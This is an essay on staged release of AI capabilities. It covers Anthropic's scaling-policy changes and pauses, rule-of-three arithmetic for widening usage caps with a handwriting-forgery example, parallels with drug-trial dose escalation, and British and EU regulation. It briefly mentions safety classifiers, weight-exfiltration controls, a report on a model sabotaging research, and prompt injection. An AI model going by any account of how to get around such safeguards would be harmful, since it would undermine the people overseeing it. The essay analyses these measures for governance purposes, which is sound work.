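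Anthropic has moved towards accepting competitive pressure in its policy on catastrophic risks. According to GovAI, the original 2023 version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic replaced that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

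Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still provides for a delay if the company has built a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Under the second condition, a competitor's progress can end the delay even if the safety argument has not been made. This follows from the idea of marginal risk, and Anthropic deserves credit for stating it openly. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewritten policy broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

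Commercial pressure does not always favour release. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (Slashdot, 2026). More than 100 staff were moving to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

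Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the pause. A single movement in the share price is weak evidence, and Anthropic, like OpenAI when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, already had recent models on sale. The pause is also set to end after six weeks rather than on a finding that the safeguards are ready. Outsiders can easily check whether Anthropic waited until January, but the wait alone will not show whether they are.

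### How far to widen a cap

Suppose that n uses of a new capability have caused no known harm. By the rule of three, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 3/n per use. If the next stage has k times as many uses, or kn, the number of harms that remains consistent with the evidence is up to

(3/n) × kn = 3k

After a stage with no recorded harm, a tenfold step leaves up to 30 harms consistent with the evidence, and a doubling leaves up to 6, whether that stage had a thousand uses or ten million. A longer clean record implies a lower rate of harm, but a tenfold step from a larger base also exposes more people, and the two effects cancel exactly. A hundredfold step, roughly what OpenAI took with DALL·E 2 in July 2022, would leave up to 300 harms possible.

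Smaller steps take longer. To grow from 1,000 uses to about a million, a developer needs ten doublings but only three tenfold steps.

A developer can also start from the number of harms it is prepared to tolerate in a stage, T, and work out the largest step it may take:

k ≤ T/3

If T is less than 3, k is less than 1, and a clean stage does not justify another of the same size. The rule therefore can't justify releasing a capability that could cause a harm nobody could accept three times, such as an epidemic. For such a capability, the developer needs evidence from tests and safeguards, because learning the rate of harm from use would be too dangerous.

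The figure of 3k is the average number of harms at the highest plausible rate, so the actual number could be higher by chance. A doubling that causes six harms on average would cause ten or more about 8% of the time.

The rule also assumes that the next users will behave like the previous ones. A developer that admits its most trustworthy applicants first breaks this assumption at every step, so it should pick at random from the waiting list. If the developer hears of only a fraction d of the harms, the limit rises to 3k/d.

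### A worked example: copying handwriting

A model could learn someone's handwriting from a single page and write new letters in it with a mechanical pen. It would be useful both to people who have lost the use of a hand and to forgers. Nobody has sold anything like it, so there is no record of harm.

The company decides that it could investigate and compensate up to 24 victims of forgery in each stage. It expects to hear of half of all forgeries within eight weeks, since many victims will learn of a forged letter only when a bank or landlord acts on it. The largest step it can take after a clean stage is therefore

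k = T × d / 3 = 24 × 0.5 / 3 = 4

The company starts with a limit of 1,000 letters, then raises it to 4,000, 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and finally about a million, waiting eight weeks for complaints before each increase. If users take four weeks to reach each limit and nobody reports a forgery, the million-letter stage begins after 60 weeks. The company produces no letters during the waits. If it did, it would have to count them towards the size of the stage.

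If the company cuts the wait to two weeks and has heard of only one forgery in ten by then, k falls to 0.8 and the company cannot expand at all.

Some stages will have reported harms. The upper limit then rises from 3 to 4.7 for one reported harm and 6.3 for two, and the permitted step shrinks accordingly.

| Forgeries reported in a stage | Upper limit on the average number of reports | Largest next stage |
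|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 4 times as many letters |
| 1 | 4.7 | 2.5 times |
| 2 | 6.3 | 1.9 times |
| 6 | 11.8 | About the same number |
| 7 | 13.1 | Fewer letters than before |

The company therefore stops the stage as soon as the seventh report arrives, and restarts at a smaller size only after improving its safeguards. It should also stop after a single case of a kind it did not plan for. A forged prescription that kills someone, for example, should not be counted with the 24 tolerable harms, which were modest thefts.

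The arithmetic is only as reliable as the guesses for T and d. The company can test d by sending forged letters to banks that have agreed to take part and counting how many notice and complain. T is a judgement about how many strangers the company may allow forgers to harm. The company has no similar way to test it, and somebody other than the product's managers should choose it.

### Who decides, and how to withdraw

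Naming a decision-maker in advance keeps a hold from continuing only because nobody thinks they are responsible for ending it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and the deployment can go ahead. They then inform the board and the trustees. A chief executive also answers for revenue, which weakens this arrangement. Anthropic partly offsets this by showing complete risk reports to at least 200 employees, letting staff report breaches anonymously, and hiring an outside reviewer about once a year to check whether the company followed its procedures. The review doesn't cover whether its decisions were good.

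Stopping a release should require less agreement than widening it. If an engineer on duty wrongly switches a product off, users lose it for a few hours or days, but wrongly widening access can hurt people permanently. ByteDance blocked photographs of real people two days after Seedance 2.0 opened for trial, while X took almost two weeks to announce a filter for Grok.

To stop a function quickly, a developer must be able to turn it off without turning off the others. In June 2026, Anthropic had to shut down two models for everyone because it could not tell which users were foreign nationals. A company that expects to exclude some users or uses later should build separate controls for them before launch.

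A product also becomes harder to withdraw as customers come to depend on it. OpenAI gave developers six months' notice when it closed Sora. That is reasonable for a commercial closure but far too long when a product is dangerous, so from the first day the contract should allow the company to suspend a new function without notice.

### Dose escalation in drug trials

Medical researchers have a long-established procedure for testing drugs that nobody has taken before. In the 3+3 design, which is common for cancer drugs, doctors give a low dose to three patients and watch them, often for three or four weeks. If none has a serious reaction, the doctors give three new patients a higher dose. If one does, they give the same dose to three more. Once two patients at the same dose have reacted seriously, the doctors stop raising the dose and usually choose the next lower one.

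Three patients without a reaction are very weak evidence of safety, since that result is compatible with a reaction rate of up to 63%. Doctors accept this because each group is tiny, they watch every patient closely, and they raise the dose in proportionally smaller steps. A developer with a capped release can copy the fixed waiting time and the written rule for what happens after one bad result and after two.

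In March 2006, researchers in London gave an experimental antibody, TGN1412, to six healthy volunteers within a couple of hours. All six suffered organ failure, even though the dose was 500 times smaller than one that had seemed safe in animals. If the researchers had treated one volunteer and waited until the next day, they would have spared the other five. European regulators later recommended such a gap. A developer releasing an AI agent could similarly let a few people use it for several days before admitting the rest of even a small first group.

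The comparison with drug trials fails in several ways. A drug trial raises the dose and keeps each group the same size, while a capped release keeps the capability the same and adds users. Giving an agent more freedom, such as letting it spend money without asking, is closer to raising a dose. Criminals also look for the easiest victims and get better with practice, which has no parallel in a drug trial. If no harm is found in the first stage, that may only be because criminals haven't heard of the product yet.

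Patients in a drug trial have also agreed to take part, and their doctors can see most of the harm because it happens in the patients' own bodies. When someone uses an AI to forge a letter, the victims haven't agreed to anything, and the developer can't see most of the harm. Drug researchers need approval from a regulator and an ethics committee before they give anyone the first dose, while many AI developers can release a capability without outside approval.

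### Stronger safeguards without proof of danger

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a product without knowing whether it had crossed one of the company's danger thresholds, and each company treated its product as if it had.

Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time allowed it to release a model with its ordinary protections, called ASL-2, only if the model was sufficiently far from the thresholds. Otherwise it had to apply a stricter standard, ASL-3. Opus 4 did much better than its predecessor on the relevant tests, and Anthropic concluded that it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3. The policy placed the burden of proof on the company, as the strong precautionary principle does, but a company that couldn't meet that burden had to strengthen its safeguards rather than hold the release.

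Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes these safeguards. Real-time classifiers look for a narrow class of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so that stealing such large files would take long enough for someone to notice. The safeguards were not meant to stop every bypass or to hide single facts that anyone can look up, and Anthropic accepted that they would sometimes block harmless questions.

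The company also said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold. Its July 2026 policy instead promises to maintain or improve them for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. That is probably right, since later models are more capable, but it shows how a temporary precaution can become permanent.

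OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate its own computer. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, its threshold for a "High" rating. It applied the safeguards for that rating anyway, including constant monitoring of conversations about biology, and released the agent to paying subscribers.

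This precaution gives up less than a hold does, because most users get the product at once. But the safeguards have to be ready. Anthropic had begun preparing ASL-3 in anticipation of models like Opus 4, but developers rarely have a stricter set of protections ready for the first product in a new modality.

Anthropic reacted more mildly to doubts about a different threshold. In February 2026, it decided that Opus 4.6 could not yet automate the company's AI research to the degree that would require further measures. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like, and it responded by publishing a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work. Publishing a report lets outsiders criticise the decision, but it does not protect anyone if the decision was wrong.

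### Capabilities outside the named risks

ChatGPT agent's main new ability was acting on websites, but OpenAI's formal precaution concerned biology. OpenAI also took steps against prompt injection, such as asking users to confirm important actions. However, its Preparedness Framework had no threshold at which prompt injection would have blocked the launch.

| Policy | Risks it names | Room for others |
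|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | A second list of risks to research. OpenAI tracks a risk formally only if it is measurable and could kill thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misaligned AI | Google can revise the list, and added manipulation in this version |
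| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Risk reports must cover at least these and explain how Anthropic chose which catastrophic risks to assess |

All three companies can add a risk to their policies, but only if somebody has already recognised it as potentially catastrophic. OpenAI also requires the risk to be measurable, which is a particular problem for a new modality because the tests may not exist yet. None of these policies would have required a formal review of a tool for copying handwriting. Anthropic says it deals with less extreme harms through its usage policy and its research on social effects, but neither sets a threshold that would delay a release.

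A company can do more than its policy requires. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's skill at breaking into software, which is not among the capability thresholds in the July 2026 policy. That decision depended on Anthropic's staff noticing the danger and caring about it. A better safeguard against oversights would be a mandatory short review whenever a product accepts a new kind of input, produces a new kind of output or can take a new kind of action, even if no one has identified a risk.

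### What the law requires before launch

Britain's Online Safety Act requires search engines and services where users share content with one another to assess the risk of illegal content before making any significant change. Ofcom's *Risk Assessment Guidance and Risk Profiles* (2026) lists new functions among the changes likely to be significant, and states that even a fairly minor change can be significant on a large service. The company must consider both intended and unintended uses, and rate the risk separately for 18 kinds of illegal content, including fraud and intimate image abuse.

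The guidance does not treat a clean record as proof of safety. A service that lets people generate or share pictures cannot rate its risk for child sexual abuse images as low merely because nobody has found any. It must also have few of the listed risk factors, such as child users or livestreaming, and must not be a file-sharing or pornography service. Alternatively, it can show that it has comprehensive systems for keeping such images out.

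The duty has large gaps, however. An existing service must complete its assessment before adding a function, but a new service has three months after opening to complete its first. A start-up could therefore launch an image editor with a public feed and assess it 12 weeks later. A voice cloner whose users share nothing on the service may not be covered at all. Once a company has done its assessment, it does not need Ofcom's permission to launch.

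Ofcom is still working out how strictly it will enforce this. Its investigation of X over Grok covers whether the company reassessed the risks before changing its service. Ofcom's *Investigation into Meta's compliance with illegal content risk assessment duties* (2026), which opened on 6 October, concerns Meta's risk assessments.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is better suited to risks that nobody has listed. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, using what they know about the model, similar models and past incidents. They must report the results to the EU's AI Office by the time the model goes on the market.

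But the safety chapter covers only the largest models and only "systemic" risks, those with a significant effect across the EU. Toh and Jain note that European law presumes such risks in models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. A specialised voice cloner or handwriting model would need far fewer, and a few hundred thefts would probably not count as systemic. Neither the British duty nor the European code specifies how many people a developer should admit at first or when to let in more.

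### Whether regulators should set the tiers

Toh and Jain propose that public bodies decide who may use which AI systems. They would sort systems into three tiers, for learning, exploration and the most powerful work. A system's tier would depend on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of the field and the evidence that it is safe. They compare three groups that could assign the tiers. Developers could do it fast, but nobody would verify their choices. Regulators have the authority, but they are slow and set crude thresholds. Toh and Jain prefer an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, that would certify each system.

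The best argument for public control is that a company that widens access slowly loses customers to one that doesn't, unless both have to follow the same rule. The leading developers say they support such control. Anthropic says in its policy that third-party oversight is the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI wrote in June that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that governments should block or reverse the release of top-tier models that fail high safety standards. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation also require risk assessments, audits and evaluators who work inside the companies.

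A regulator could also pool evidence. Suppose five companies sell similar handwriting tools and each has produced 10,000 letters with no known forgery. Based on its own record alone, a company expanding to 100,000 letters would have to allow for up to 30 forgeries. Pooling all 50,000 letters lowers that limit to 6. This works only if the tools, users and methods of counting are similar. A regulator could require that, but competitors are unlikely to arrange it among themselves.

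The main argument against regulators is that they are slow. Amodei himself compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The British system partly supports this argument. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a parliamentary committee, explains that the regulator has to go to court to block a service, and that it needs almost as much evidence for a temporary order as for a permanent one.

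Regulators may also lack the right information. Statement's *Tech Giant Anthropic Echoes Musk With Call for Global AI Pause* describes an American plan that would give the government access to the most advanced models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it, and let the government oversee who those partners are. In that time, the government could test some of what a model can do, but it couldn't see how the public will use it. Toh and Jain would consider a system's history of incidents, but a new modality has none. They would give an unproven system the narrowest access in its tier, or move it to a stricter tier, until the developer supplies evidence. If only wider use can produce that evidence, the system could stay restricted indefinitely.

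Release rules will not reach every developer. Toh and Jain concede that weights leak, that some countries will allow their publication, and that restricting the best systems concentrates power. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) doubts that rival states would join an institution that required them to share data and perhaps give up an advantage. Anthropic has made a related point about pausing development: training runs are easy to hide, and whoever carries on could take the lead (Quartz, 2026). Concealment is less of a problem for public releases, because a company cannot sell a product to millions of people in secret.

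The developer of a hosted product is usually better placed than a regulator to choose the size of each stage, since it sees the requests and can stop the service within minutes. A regulator is better placed to demand written exit conditions, collect reports of harm from every company and order a temporary stop. Griffiths suggests that Parliament consider giving Ofcom an interim power to order such stops in urgent cases, with limits and safeguards. The American order that shut off Mythos 5 is a good reason to include those limits and safeguards. Any public check on open weights has to come before publication.
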